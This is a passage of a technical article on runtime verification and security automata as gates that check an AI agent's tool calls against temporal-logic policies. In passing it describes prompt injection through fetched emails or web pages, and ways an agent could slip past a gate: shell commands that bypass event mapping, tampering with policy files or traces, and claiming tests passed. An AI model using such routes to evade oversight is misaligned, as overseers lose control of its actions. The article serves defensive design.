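# Runtime verification of execution traces as a safety gate for AI agents and the code they run

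## How a gate checks an execution trace before an action runs

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that checks a program by following what it does as it runs. The program emits a record of its steps, and a second program compares that record with a formally written rule. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines the field as checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. The name dates to a 2001 workshop, and some of the early tools came from NASA's Ames Research Center, where Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu worked on software for spacecraft and rovers.

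Each recorded step is an event, and the events of one execution, in sequence, make up its trace. While the program is still running, only a prefix of the trace exists, namely the part so far. A policy is a declarative statement of which traces are permissible, and a monitor is the program that reads a trace and decides whether the policy holds. Monitors can work offline, on stored logs, or online, beside the running program. Either way, as Leucker and Schallhart point out, runtime verification proper only detects violations and does not normally change what the program does. A gate goes further: it is a monitor that stands in front of an action and has the power to stop it. (Usage varies. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, a textbook chapter of 2018, warns that researchers disagree even about how "runtime verification" differs from "runtime monitoring".)

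The programs considered here are AI agents and the code they run. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that can act. The model produces only text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then proposes its next step. A gate can be placed between the model's proposal and the software's execution of it.

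Agents need such checks partly because of prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, so an attacker can plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent's tools fetch. If the attack works, the agent calls its tools on the attacker's behalf, with the user's permissions.

Many guardrails against this are per-call rules, which decide from the proposed action alone. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) lists typical examples, such as refusing a transfer above some amount, restricting the agent to permitted tools, and asking the user before any deletion. The researchers object that the harm often can't be found in any single call. A transfer may be dangerous because of where the payee's name came from, and a deletion because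 nobody approved it. To catch such cases, a policy has to be history-dependent, meaning that its verdict on an action depends on earlier events.

### The gate's loop

For every action that the model proposes, the gate goes through the same steps.

1. It intercepts the tool call before anything runs and translates it into the event name that the policy uses. This translation is the event mapping.
2. It appends the event, provisionally, to the trace so far.
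3. The monitor evaluates the policy on the extended trace.
4. If the policy holds, the gate lets the call through. If not, it refuses the call, or holds it back and asks a person.
5. It records the outcome, which is either the executed call with its result or the refusal.

The gate should add a proposed action to the trace only provisionally. Suppose a policy permits one deployment per approval. If a refused deployment stayed in the trace as a deployment, it would use up the approval, and the gate would block a later legitimate attempt. A refusal therefore needs its own event name.

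A trace needs to record the results of tool calls as well as the calls themselves. Only the result of a test run shows whether the tests passed, for example, so the gate has to write that result into the trace before relying on it. In the system model of Kekatos and colleagues, the trace consists of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results. It excludes the model's internal reasoning, so a policy can constrain the agent's actions but not its reasons for them.

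The run usually continues after a refusal. The model typically receives an error message and may try another way to reach the same goal. Kekatos and colleagues did not study how agents adapt to refusals because they worked from recorded runs, and replaying those runs cannot show how an agent would have responded.

### How this differs from testing, proof and a model as judge

A tester runs a program on chosen inputs, usually before release, and compares the outputs with the expected ones, whereas a monitor checks the program on whatever inputs it happens to receive. Leucker and Schallhart consider runtime verification closest to oracle-based testing, in which a separate component (the oracle) judges the outputs. The difference is that developers usually write a test oracle by hand, while a tool generates the monitor from a high-level specification. They remark that keeping the monitor in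 the shipped product amounts to a kind of continuous testing.

Model checking, the most automatic form of proof before execution, examines every execution of a model of the system, while a monitor examines one execution. The difference in computational complexity is large even in simple cases. For nondeterministic finite automata, deciding whether one automaton's language contains another's is PSPACE-complete, while deciding whether an automaton accepts a given word is NLOGSPACE-complete. Model checking also needs a model of manageable size, which nobody has for a large language model reading arbitrary web pages. A monitor doesn't need one because it can treat the system as a black box.

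Checking single traces doesn't cover every possible run, so it cannot prove a system correct. Havelund and Roşu acknowledged this limit of their framework in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), but expected engineers to accept it in exchange for a method that scales. The limit arguably matters less for a gate than for a debugging tool. A debugging tool can miss bad runs that it did not observe, while a gate that checks every run needs to catch a bad action only when a run reaches it.

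The closest alternative to a runtime monitor is a language model that checks each action before it runs. *StepGuard* (2026), for instance, inserts a trained guard model before tool execution and measures both how often attacks succeed and how much useful work the agent still completes. Unlike a monitor over structured events, such a model can assess whether an email is threatening or a document misleading. Kekatos and colleagues place policies about the meaning of free text outside the monitor's scope. But a model that reads untrusted text is open to the same attack as the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues raised this concern about benchmarks scored by a language model, since an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the evaluator. A monitor that evaluates a formula doesn't follow instructions in the data, though an attacker may still try to forge the events it reads.

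### Safety, liveness and the temporal operators

Not every requirement suits a gate, and a distinction from the 1970s helps to sort them. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both exact. Let $S$ be the set of program states, $S^*$ the finite sequences of states and $S^\omega$ the infinite ones, and let $\sigma_i$ be the first $i$ states of an execution $\sigma$. (Sequences of events work in the same way.) A property $P$ is a safety property if and only if

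$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\ \sigma \not\models P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i \ge 0\ \ \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \not\models P.$$

In words, every execution that violates $P$ has a point after which no continuation can repair it. $P$ is a liveness property if and only if

$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\ \ \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\ \alpha\beta \models P,$$

so that every finite beginning still has some continuation that satisfies $P$.

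"The agent never deploys without approval" is a safety property, because an unapproved deployment violates it beyond repair. "After each deployment the agent eventually runs a health check" is a liveness property. The check could still come however long the agent delays, so a gate can never refuse a particular step for violating this requirement. Such a requirement can often be rewritten as a safety property. For example, "The agent runs a health check before its next deployment" is a safety property, because a second deployment without a check violates it beyond repair. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed requirement always has a safety part that a gate can check. The theory of security automata formalizes this intuition and proves which policies a gate can enforce.

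Policies of this kind need a language for order in time, and temporal logic supplies one. Havelund and Roşu define its past-time operators on a finite trace, evaluated at the current step $n$:

- *once* F holds if F held at some step from 1 to $n$.
- *always* F, in its past form, holds if F held at every step from 1 to $n$.
- F *since* G holds if G held at some step $j$ and F has held at every step after $j$, up to and including $n$.

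*Eventually* F holds if F is true now or at some later step. It may have no definite value on a prefix of the run, so Leucker and Schallhart use three verdicts of true, false and inconclusive. Over the whole run, "eventually p" and "always not p" are both inconclusive until p occurs, after which the first is true and the second is false. A gate still has to act when the verdict is inconclusive. For a safety policy, it can allow the action if no violation has occurred so far.

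*Since* has a weak version that also holds when F has been true throughout and G has never occurred. Under a rule such as "no edit since the tests passed", the weak version would let an agent that has edited nothing deploy without ever running a test.

*On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) shows that safety properties are exactly the "always past" properties, which require some condition on the prefix to hold at every step. There are as many safety properties as real numbers but far fewer formulas, so the operators above can express only some of these conditions. They can express the paper's example, "a before b", as "if b, then once a". If b is an action and a is an approval, this formula is a policy that a gate can evaluate when the agent proposes the action.

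### A deployment policy

Take a coding agent that can change files, run tests and deploy the result. It may deploy only if the tests have passed since the last edit and an approval exists. With the strong version of *since*, the policy reads:

`always (deploy → ((not edit) since test_pass) and (once approve))`

In the trace `edit, test_pass, approve, deploy`, the tests passed at step 2 and no edit followed before the deployment, so the *since* condition holds. The approval at step 3 satisfies the *once* condition. The gate therefore allows the `deploy` call.

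If the agent edits again after the approval, the trace becomes `edit, test_pass, approve, edit, deploy`. The two conditions change as follows.

| Step | Event | (not edit) since test_pass | once approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit | false | false |
| 2 | test_pass | true | false |
| 3 | approve | true | true |
| 4 | edit | false | true |
| 5 | deploy | false | true |

The late edit makes the *since* condition false, and nothing restores it before step 5. The gate refuses the deployment.

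A per-call rule cannot separate these cases because it bases its verdict only on the proposed call, which is `deploy` with the same arguments in both traces. It must therefore return the same verdict for both, either blocking the tested version or letting the untested one through. A realistic `deploy` call would name the code version, which differs after the late edit, but the rule would still have to look up earlier test results to determine whether that version passed, so its verdict would depend on history.

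A programmer could keep a flag that is set when the tests pass and cleared on every edit. This works, and Kekatos and colleagues grant that stateful rules with enough custom code can encode checks on a finite history. They object that each application then needs its own imperative code, which is hard to audit or reuse, whereas a formula states the requirement once and a general tool can derive the bookkeeping from it.

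The gate enforces only what the formula states, which may be less than its author intended. In the trace `edit, test_pass, approve, edit, test_pass, deploy`, both conditions hold and the gate allows the deployment, although the person approved an earlier version of the code. If approval should lapse with each edit, the policy needs `(not edit) since approve` in place of `once approve`. Another fix is to tie approval to a particular object, as Kekatos and colleagues do in their template for irreversible actions, where a destructive action on an object requires an earlier approval for that same object. Such a policy needs a more expressive logic, with variables that range over the data in the events.

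The events must also be reliable. `test_pass` should come from the test runner's exit status. If the mapping produced it whenever the model wrote that all tests had passed, the model could satisfy the same formula without running any tests.

### The reference monitor

What a gate needs apart from a good policy is an old question in computer security. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different clearances could safely share one computer. The danger was a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. The report's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised references. Anderson set three requirements for it:

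- It must always be invoked. If some programs can run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism, and they too must then be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.
- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker can simply switch the check off.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Without that, nobody can know that it works in all cases.

One commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, met none of the requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always apply. Counting the supervisor as part of the mechanism did not help, because the supervisor and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000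 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several teams had also broken into the system already, so it was not protected against tampering.

Anderson's monitor consults a table of users, objects and privileges, so in its basic form it is a per-call rule. Its three requirements also apply to gates that read a trace. If the gate for the deployment policy wraps the `deploy` tool, but the agent can also start the deployment script directly from a shell, the gate is not always invoked. The agent can also use the shell to change a file without producing an `edit` event, which makes the history inaccurate even if every deployment passes through the gate. An agent with write access to the policy file or the stored trace can tamper with the gate. A formal monitor can be small, since the deployment policy needs only two truth values carried from step to step, but the event mapping is also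 part of the trusted code and may be much larger. A language model used as a judge cannot meet the size requirement as Anderson meant it.

The reference monitor also depends on assumptions that it cannot check. Anderson lists reliable identification of all users and protected communication between users and the system. In the deployment policy, an `approve` event is therefore only as reliable as the system's evidence that an authorised person sent it.

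### AgentDojo and τ-bench

AgentDojo is one of two public benchmarks often used to measure agents and their guardrails. Its first version gives an agent 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking) and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, in which the tools return data containing injected instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900. Deterministic functions check the state of the simulated environment to determine whether the user's task and the attack succeeded.

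In the other benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer whom the agent must serve under a written company policy, in 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The score depends on the final state of the database and on whether the agent's replies contain the required information. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), a successor, τ²-bench, lets the customer call tools as well and adds 114 telecom tasks.

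Scores of this kind measure only the final state of a run, so they can miss violations of a history-dependent policy, which governs the steps leading to that state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still earn full marks after returning an order without the explicit confirmation that company policy requires, because the database ends up the same.

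## Security automata: which policies a gate can enforce

A gate checks the steps leading up to an action, so it can catch the missing confirmation that τ-bench's final-state score overlooks. Still, there are requirements that no gate can enforce. Schneider (2000) began identifying them in *Enforceable Security Policies* by studying monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. He called this class of mechanisms EM, for execution monitoring. It includes reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system and hardware protection. An EM mechanism uses only the steps taken so far, so the class excludes compilers and theorem provers, which analyse a program's text and can draw conclusions about runs that have not happened.

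### A security automaton at work

Schneider writes policies as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more initial states, a set of input symbols (here, the events of the trace) and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and event. It reads the trace one event at a time and rejects the trace as soon as no transition fits the next event. It has no final state, so the definition also works for runs that never end.

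His first example forbids sending messages after reading a file. A version for secret files needs two states:

- *Clean* is the initial state. The event `read_secret` moves the automaton to *tainted*, and every other event leaves it in *clean*.
- *Tainted* has no transition for `send`. Every other event leaves the automaton in *tainted*, so there is no way back.

On the trace `send, read_secret, edit, send`, the automaton behaves as follows.

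| Step | Proposed event | State before | State after | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | send | clean | clean | allows |
| 2 | read_secret | clean | tainted | allows |
| 3 | edit | tainted | tainted | allows |
| 4 | send | tainted | none | refuses |

In temporal logic, the same policy is `always (send → not once read_secret)`, and the automaton's state is the current truth value of `once read_secret`.

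Drawing states and arrows soon becomes impractical, so Schneider also encodes the state in variables and writes the transitions as conditional updates. One of his examples keeps sets of users, objects and access rights, much like Anderson's table, and updates them as events occur. A user may grant a right to an object only while holding the control right for it. In principle, the variables could grow without bound. For example, a policy requiring a value to always equal the sum of its earlier values has to store an ever larger number. But Schneider saw no sign that real security policies need much storage.

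He was more worried about the event names. The automaton captures the requirement only if `send` covers every way of sending a message, and some may be deep inside the system. An agent with a shell can send data by email, by pushing to a code repository, or by requesting a web address that contains the data. If the event mapping misses one of these, the automaton stays in *tainted* and the gate lets the data out.

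### Why a monitor that can only halt enforces only safety properties

Schneider defines a security policy broadly, as a predicate $\mathcal{P}$ on the set $\Pi$ of all executions that a program can produce. He derives three conditions from what an EM mechanism can observe and do. Let $\Psi$ be the set of all finite and infinite sequences of steps, and let $\sigma_i$ be the first $i$ steps of a sequence $\sigma$.

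1. The monitor sees one execution, so it needs a test $\hat{P}$ that applies to single executions. The policy must therefore have the form $\mathcal{P}(\Pi):\ \forall \sigma \in \Pi:\ \hat{P}(\sigma)$.
2. The monitor cannot see the future. Suppose a finite execution $\tau$ fails the test, although some continuation of it would pass. The program might stop right there, so the monitor has to prohibit $\tau$ already, and with it every continuation: $\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall \sigma \in \Psi:\ \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$.
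3. The monitor must reject a bad execution after finitely many steps: $\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \neg\hat{P}(\sigma_i)$.

If an execution violates the policy, then by the third condition some finite prefix of it already violates the policy, and by the second, so does every continuation of that prefix. This is the definition of a safety property, extended to finite executions. Therefore, no EM mechanism can enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

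The second condition also implies that every prefix of a permissible execution is itself permissible, so the program may stop at any point. Schneider illustrates this with a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except deliver the service. An automaton can enforce that rule, but the seller also complies by doing nothing at all. Guaranteed delivery, like the eventual health check after a deployment, is not a safety property. (AgentLTL and ContrAgent, two systems for agents, deal with such duties, which a prefix leaves undecided.)

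A fixed limit can turn such a requirement into a safety property. For example, "nobody waits forever for a resource" can become "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum". Enforcing a stronger policy also enforces the weaker one, but it forbids some harmless runs and, in the extreme case, every run. Several monitors in a row enforce all of their policies, so an organisation can write many small policies instead of one large one.

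EM mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, but they cannot enforce all of them. Schneider gave an example of one they cannot enforce, which involves the clock.

### Non-interference compares several traces

Non-interference is the requirement that secret inputs must not affect public outputs. It already fails Schneider's first condition.

Suppose an agent reads a confidential file about a possible merger and then answers an outsider's request for a meeting. In one trace, the merger is going ahead according to the file, and the agent proposes Tuesday; in another, the request is the same but the merger is off, and the agent proposes Thursday. Neither reply looks suspicious, but if the day always depends on the file, an outsider who knows the pattern can work out from the reply whether the merger is going ahead.

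For a deterministic program, the requirement is

$$\forall \sigma, \tau \in \Pi:\ \mathrm{in}_{pub}(\sigma) = \mathrm{in}_{pub}(\tau)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{out}_{pub}(\sigma) = \mathrm{out}_{pub}(\tau),$$

where $\mathrm{in}_{pub}$ and $\mathrm{out}_{pub}$ are the public inputs and outputs of a trace. The formula quantifies over two traces, and no test of single traces can replace it. A program that can produce only the first trace above satisfies the requirement, and so does a program that can produce only the second. A test of single traces would thus have to accept both traces. It would then also accept the program that produces both, which is the one that leaks.

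Schneider argues from a slightly different version, which forbids any correlation between secret and public values. The set of all possible sequences contains no such correlation, but a subset of it may, so a set can satisfy this policy while one of its subsets violates it. That can't happen with a policy that tests each execution separately, because if every execution in a set passes, so does every execution in a subset.

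Computer scientists call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. A gate has only one trace to check. One might rerun the agent with a different secret and compare the replies, but a language model usually samples its output at random and may propose different days for the same file. One would then have to compare the probabilities of the replies, which take many runs to estimate.

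A gate can still enforce a safety property that is stronger than non-interference, such as "no send after reading a secret file", provided that `send` covers every public channel. This policy blocks the leak about the merger, but also every harmless email the agent might send after opening the file. According to Schneider, EM mechanisms that claim to prevent information flow all enforce a policy of this kind, which implies the absence of a flow but is not equivalent to it. FORGE evaluates Datalog policies over a graph of events and approximates information flow more finely by tracking dependencies.

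### Inlined reference monitors

An automaton needs a place to run. A monitor in a separate process is easy to protect, but each check then costs a switch between processes, and the monitor sees only the events that cross the boundary, such as calls to the operating system. Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, put the automaton into the program itself. This became known as an inlined reference monitor. Their tool, SASI, rewrites compiled code before it runs, in four phases:

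1. It inserts a copy of the automaton before every instruction.
2. It evaluates each transition condition as far as the instruction that follows allows. Before an addition, for example, the condition "this is a send" is false.
3. It deletes the transitions whose conditions are false, which removes most copies entirely.
4. It compiles what is left into ordinary instructions.

Very little code remains for the policy "no send after a file read" in Java. The rewritten program sets a state variable to 1 before the call that reads a file. It checks this variable before the call that writes to a network connection, and halts unless the variable is still 0.

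The program and its monitor now share the same memory, so the tool must prevent the program from altering the state variable, jumping past the checks or changing its own code. Java's type rules prevent most of this. The added variable has a name and a type that the original code cannot reach, and the program cannot jump into the inserted code. SASI must also prevent programs from loading new classes as they run. The version for Intel processors had no such type rules, so it first merged in a memory-protection policy and relied on the compiler to produce code of a regular form.

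Erlingsson and Schneider measured the overhead in Java by rebuilding the Java 1.1 SecurityManager, which made Java's own security checks, as an automaton of about four pages. It called the same check functions at the same points, and in small benchmarks its overhead did not differ statistically from that of the original. It was also easier to change, because adding a checkpoint meant editing the policy, whereas Sun's design required a new release of Java. The rewriter could leave out checks that were certain to succeed, and Erlingsson and Schneider inferred from another project's data that this might make some programs up to four times faster. The Intel version had higher overhead. With memory protection alone, three test programs took between 1.4 and 3.6 times as long as the unmodified ones, compared with 1.3 to 2.4 times for a tool built for that single policy.

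Erlingsson and Schneider (2000) built two inlined monitors for Java's stack inspection policy in *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection*. Under this policy, a permission depends on the chain of methods that led to the request. One monitor was competitive with Java's built-in mechanism.

These results concern speed, but the 1999 paper also describes other weaknesses, and its two authors thought that neither version of SASI could become practical. The policy language represented all the relevant history as a single unstructured state and could not store a string, so even a rule that certain operations must use the same file name was awkward to write. Machine instructions were also too low a level for most policies. Intel code has no explicit function calls, so policy writers had to recognise them from patterns of instructions. Even in richer languages, it is non-trivial to guarantee that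 the monitor intercepts every relevant event, according to Vanoverberghe and Piessens in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*.

A gate could inline an automaton into code that an agent writes by rewriting the script before running it, but nobody can inline one into the language model itself, because its weights contain no instruction that means "send". Rewriting Python is harder than rewriting Java was, because Python programs routinely load and generate code as they run. The agent's tool calls mostly avoid the problem of low-level events, since a call named `deploy` is already an event at the level of the policy. A shell command is closer to Intel code, and the gate has to work out what it means.

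### Suppressing and inserting events

An EM mechanism terminates the program, whereas a gate for an agent usually refuses one call and lets the run continue. Schneider found that allowing refusal as well as termination does not change the set of enforceable policies. A monitor that could never terminate the program would enforce fewer policies, because some safety properties can leave the program with no permitted next step.

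*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the monitor more power over the trace. An edit automaton can stop the run, suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action the program never proposed. A monitor that can both suppress and insert actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

The policy that every payment must come with a ledger entry is not a safety property, because a later event can repair a violation. The trace `pay` violates the policy, but `pay, record` satisfies it. If a monitor that can only halt allows `pay`, the agent may stop before recording the payment. If it halts at `pay`, it blocks a legitimate run. An edit automaton instead suppresses `pay` until the agent proposes `record`, then inserts the payment and lets the entry through. If the agent never proposes `record`, no payment takes place.

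For an agent, this works only with some tools. When the agent calls `pay`, the gate would have to return a placeholder result, such as a notice that the payment is queued. That may be acceptable for payments and emails, but not for a database query, because the agent needs the answer to choose its next step. The abstract automaton also does not model the possibility that the payment service fails after the gate has released both actions.

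Insertion adds to the part of the system that must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. For example, a gate could run a missing health check itself before it allows the next deployment, but that part would then have to include the code and permissions to run the check.

### Verdicts that no monitor can compute

No monitor can correctly enforce a safety property if no algorithm can always tell whether an action violates it. An example is the policy that an agent may run only scripts that eventually finish. This is a safety property because a call that starts an endless script violates the policy, and nothing later can undo the violation. But because of the halting problem, no algorithm can decide for every script whether it will finish, so the gate cannot reliably tell at the time of the call whether to allow it.

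*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) uses computability theory to correct the earlier account of execution monitors and to classify enforceable policies. It also characterises which policies program rewriting can enforce. Some of the resulting classes match known classes from complexity theory and others do not. Hamlen's dissertation, *Security Policy Enforcement by Automated Program-Rewriting* (2006), presents rewriting as a third approach, alongside monitoring code and rejecting it before it runs. He writes that, for many important policies, detecting a violation in time takes a lot of computation or is provably impossible.

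A gate that can rewrite scripts does not have to predict whether a script will finish, because it can add a time limit that stops every script after, for example, ten minutes. The limit would also stop a legitimate script that needs eleven. Schneider left rewriting out of EM for a related reason. Rewriting first requires a definition of when a modified program counts as equivalent to the original.

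### Events that a monitor can only observe

A gate cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a company's rule that its agent must file a report within an hour of any security incident. The rule is a safety property because once the hour has passed without a report, nothing can repair the violation. At minute 59, the gate can refuse every other call or terminate the agent, but the hour will still run out. A monitor can stop a program, and even an individual clock, but it cannot stop time. Schneider noted the same difficulty with a limit on waiting time.

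Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this difficulty into the theory. They divide the set $\Sigma$ of events into those that the monitor can prevent, which they call controllable, and a set $O$ of those that it can only observe. Let $U$ be the set of traces that can occur at all, $\Sigma^*O$ the finite traces that end in an only-observable event, and $\Sigma^\infty$ all finite and infinite traces. An enforceable policy $P$ must then satisfy a stricter version of safety:

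$$\forall \sigma \in U:\ \sigma \notin P \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \sigma_i \notin \Sigma^*O\ \wedge\ \forall \tau \in \Sigma^\infty:\ \sigma_i\tau \notin P \cap U.$$

In words, every violating trace must have a prefix that can no longer be extended to a compliant trace and that does not end in an event the gate can only observe. Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when it meets this condition, the empty trace complies, and an algorithm can decide which finite traces are prefixes of compliant ones. They assume that an algorithm can also decide which finite traces are possible. Their conditions are both necessary and sufficient, whereas Schneider's were only necessary.

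To apply the condition to the report, suppose the clock emits a `tick` every minute. After `incident` and 60 ticks, the agent can still comply by filing the report, but the next `tick` makes the violation final. The gate can only observe that `tick`. The violation therefore has no suitable point of no return, and the policy fails the condition.

If the hour began with a tool call, such as accepting an order, a gate could avoid every missed deadline by refusing all orders. Basin and colleagues rule this out by requiring a monitor to be transparent (it never interferes with a compliant run) as well as sound (it prevents every violation).

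The company can instead adopt a related policy that does meet the condition. It could count steps instead of minutes, as Schneider suggests for waiting times, and require the report to be among the agent's next ten tool calls. If the first nine calls don't include the report, the gate refuses any other tenth call, although an agent that makes no further calls also complies. The company could also keep the time limit and have the gate refuse everything except the report from minute 50 onwards. Basin and colleagues show that a rule of this form is enforceable, using a policy that forbids logins for three time units after a failed one. The gate has to control only the logins and can observe the failures and the clock. A gate with the powers of an edit automaton could also file a standard report itself at minute 59.

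Even a policy that doesn't involve time may be unenforceable if a failure the monitor can't prevent would violate it. In one example from Basin and colleagues, a system must respond to a failure by undoing its actions in reverse order before it does anything else. A second failure during the undoing violates the policy immediately, and the monitor can observe that failure but not stop it.

If a policy is written as a deterministic finite automaton, a simple check can find such defects by looking for a state that a compliant run can reach and in which an only-observable event leads to rejection. Deciding enforceability is harder in general. It is PSPACE-complete for finite automata and for temporal logic without time limits, and EXPSPACE-complete for temporal logic that can express deadlines. No algorithm can decide it for automata with a stack, which the undo policy needs.

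### An agent's preventable and observable events

Basin and colleagues did not write about AI agents, but their division carries over to an agent's trace quite directly.

| Event | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | preventable | The model only proposes it, and the software waits for the gate |
| Tool result | only observable | The tool has already acted when the result arrives |
| User message | only observable | The user decides whether and when to send it |
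| Passage of time | only observable | Stopping the agent does not stop the clock |

Once a tool has run, the gate can't undo what the tool did, but it may be able to withhold the result from the model. A policy about what the model reads should therefore treat the delivery of the result as a separate, preventable event. A gate at the level of tool calls can block a shell command as a whole, but once the command starts, the gate can't observe or control the steps inside it.

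The gate can enforce the deployment policy. It can only observe test results and approvals, but every violation ends in `deploy`, which it can refuse. It can likewise enforce any policy of the form `always (call → condition on the past)`, as long as it can prevent the call and compute the condition. It cannot enforce "no test may fail after a deployment", because violations of that policy end in a tool result, which it can only observe. It can enforce "no further deployment while a test is failing", but this leaves the faulty version running until someone replaces it.

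## JavaMOP and MonPoly: monitoring temporal logic policies

A gate can enforce `always (call → condition on the past)` only if it can evaluate the condition before each call. Rereading the whole trace every time would take longer as the trace grew. Havelund and Roşu avoid this for past-time temporal logic with monitors that keep only a few bits, whatever the length of the trace. JavaMOP extends such monitors to events that carry data, and MonPoly handles both data and time limits in a single logic.

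### Updating a formula one event at a time

The value of a past-time operator at the current step depends only on what holds now and on the operator's own value one step earlier:

- *once* F holds if F holds now, or if *once* F held at the previous step.
- *always* F, in its past form, holds if F holds now and *always* F held at the previous step.
- F *since* G, in its strong form, holds if G holds now, or if F holds now and F *since* G held at the previous step.

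The deployment policy contains two such conditions. Let $s$ be the bit for "no edit since the tests passed" and $a$ the bit for "someone has approved". At step $i$,

$$s_i = \mathit{test\_pass}_i \lor (\lnot \mathit{edit}_i \land s_{i-1}), \qquad a_i = \mathit{approve}_i \lor a_{i-1},$$

and both bits start as false. In the run below, the agent edits a file after the approval, meets a refusal and then runs the tests again.

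| Step | Event | Old $s$ | test_pass or (not edit and old $s$) | New $s$ | New $a$ | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit | false | false or (false and false) | false | false | allows |
| 2 | test_pass | false | true or (true and false) | true | false | records |
| 3 | approve | true | false or (true and true) | true | true | records |
| 4 | edit | true | false or (false and true) | false | true | allows |
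| 5 | deploy | false | false or (true and false) | false | true | refuses |
| 6 | test_pass | false | true or (true and false) | true | true | records |
| 7 | deploy | true | false or (true and true) | true | true | allows |

Havelund and Roşu's tool generates a program of this kind from any past-time formula. It numbers the subformulas so that every formula has a lower number than its parts. The program evaluates them from the highest number down, so it computes each formula's parts before the formula itself. One array holds the current step's values and another holds the previous step's. With $n$ events and subformulas numbered 0 to $m$, the running time is proportional to $n \cdot m$ and the arrays take $2(m+1)$ bits. The deployment policy has nine subformulas inside the outer *always*, so it needs 18 bits. Havelund and Roşu then reduce the memory to one bit per temporal operator, because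 the next step reads only the old values that those operators need. For the deployment policy, this leaves just $s$ and $a$.

Keeping old and new values separate also lets a gate compute the new bits for a proposed call and discard them if it rejects the call.

The logic itself takes very little computation. According to Havelund and Roşu, most of the work is in evaluating the basic propositions, so they rearrange the formula to skip any whose value makes no difference. While $s$ is false, for example, the monitor doesn't need to check whether an event is an edit, since only a passing test can change $s$. This could save significant time when monitoring an agent, because deciding whether a shell command edits a file may take far longer than updating two bits.

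Their monitors can start at any moment during a run, but then they lack the earlier history. Under the deployment policy, a gate that starts late misses any earlier approval and blocks a legitimate deployment, which is inconvenient but safe. But if the policy is "no send after reading a secret file", a gate that starts after the read lets the data out.

### One monitor for each object

Two bits for the whole run are not enough when events carry data. If a person approves commit A (a commit is a saved version of the code), $a$ becomes true and the agent may deploy commit B, even if no one approved B.

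Roşu and Chen (2011), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, solve this with a technique called parametric slicing. The user writes a policy as if only one commit existed, then declares the commit a parameter, written $\Lambda c.\,P$. The tool divides the trace into one slice per commit and checks each slice with its own copy of an ordinary monitor. For example, if the policy is `always (deploy → once approve)` and the trace is `approve⟨A⟩, deploy⟨B⟩, deploy⟨A⟩`, the slice for A is `approve, deploy`, which satisfies the policy, and the slice for B is `deploy`, which violates it.

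Slicing is harder when a policy has several parameters and some events mention only one of them. Roşu and Chen's example concerns Java collections and iterators. An iterator hands out the elements of a collection one at a time, and the program must not change the collection in the meantime. Consider this trace:

`createIter⟨c1,i1⟩, next⟨i1⟩, createIter⟨c1,i2⟩, updateColl⟨c1⟩, next⟨i1⟩`

The change to collection `c1` belongs in the slices of both iterators, although the event has neither iterator as a parameter. The slice for `c1` and `i1` is `createIter, next, updateColl, next`, which breaks the rule. The slice for `c1` and `i2` is `createIter, updateColl`, which obeys the rule because the program never uses `i2` after the change. Roşu and Chen prove the correctness of an algorithm that sends each event to the right slices as it arrives, without rereading the trace. A gate would need the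 same technique for a rule against deploying from a frozen repository, because the event `freeze⟨r⟩` has only the repository as a parameter but must reach the monitor of every commit in it.

The slices no longer contain parameters, so any method for checking ordinary traces can process them. JavaMOP, which implements the technique for Java programs, therefore offers a choice of specification languages. *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing* (Guan and Legunsen, 2024) lists past-time and future-time temporal logic, extended regular expressions, finite-state machines, context-free grammars and string-rewriting systems. Roşu and Chen show three ways to write the rule that a program may request an iterator's next element only after checking that there is one.

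- The finite-state machine has the states *unknown*, *more* and *none*. A check leads to *more* or *none*, depending on its answer. Calling `next` leads from *more* back to *unknown*, and it is an error in the other two states.
- The regular expression `(hasnexttrue+ next | hasnextfalse*)*` describes the permitted sequences.
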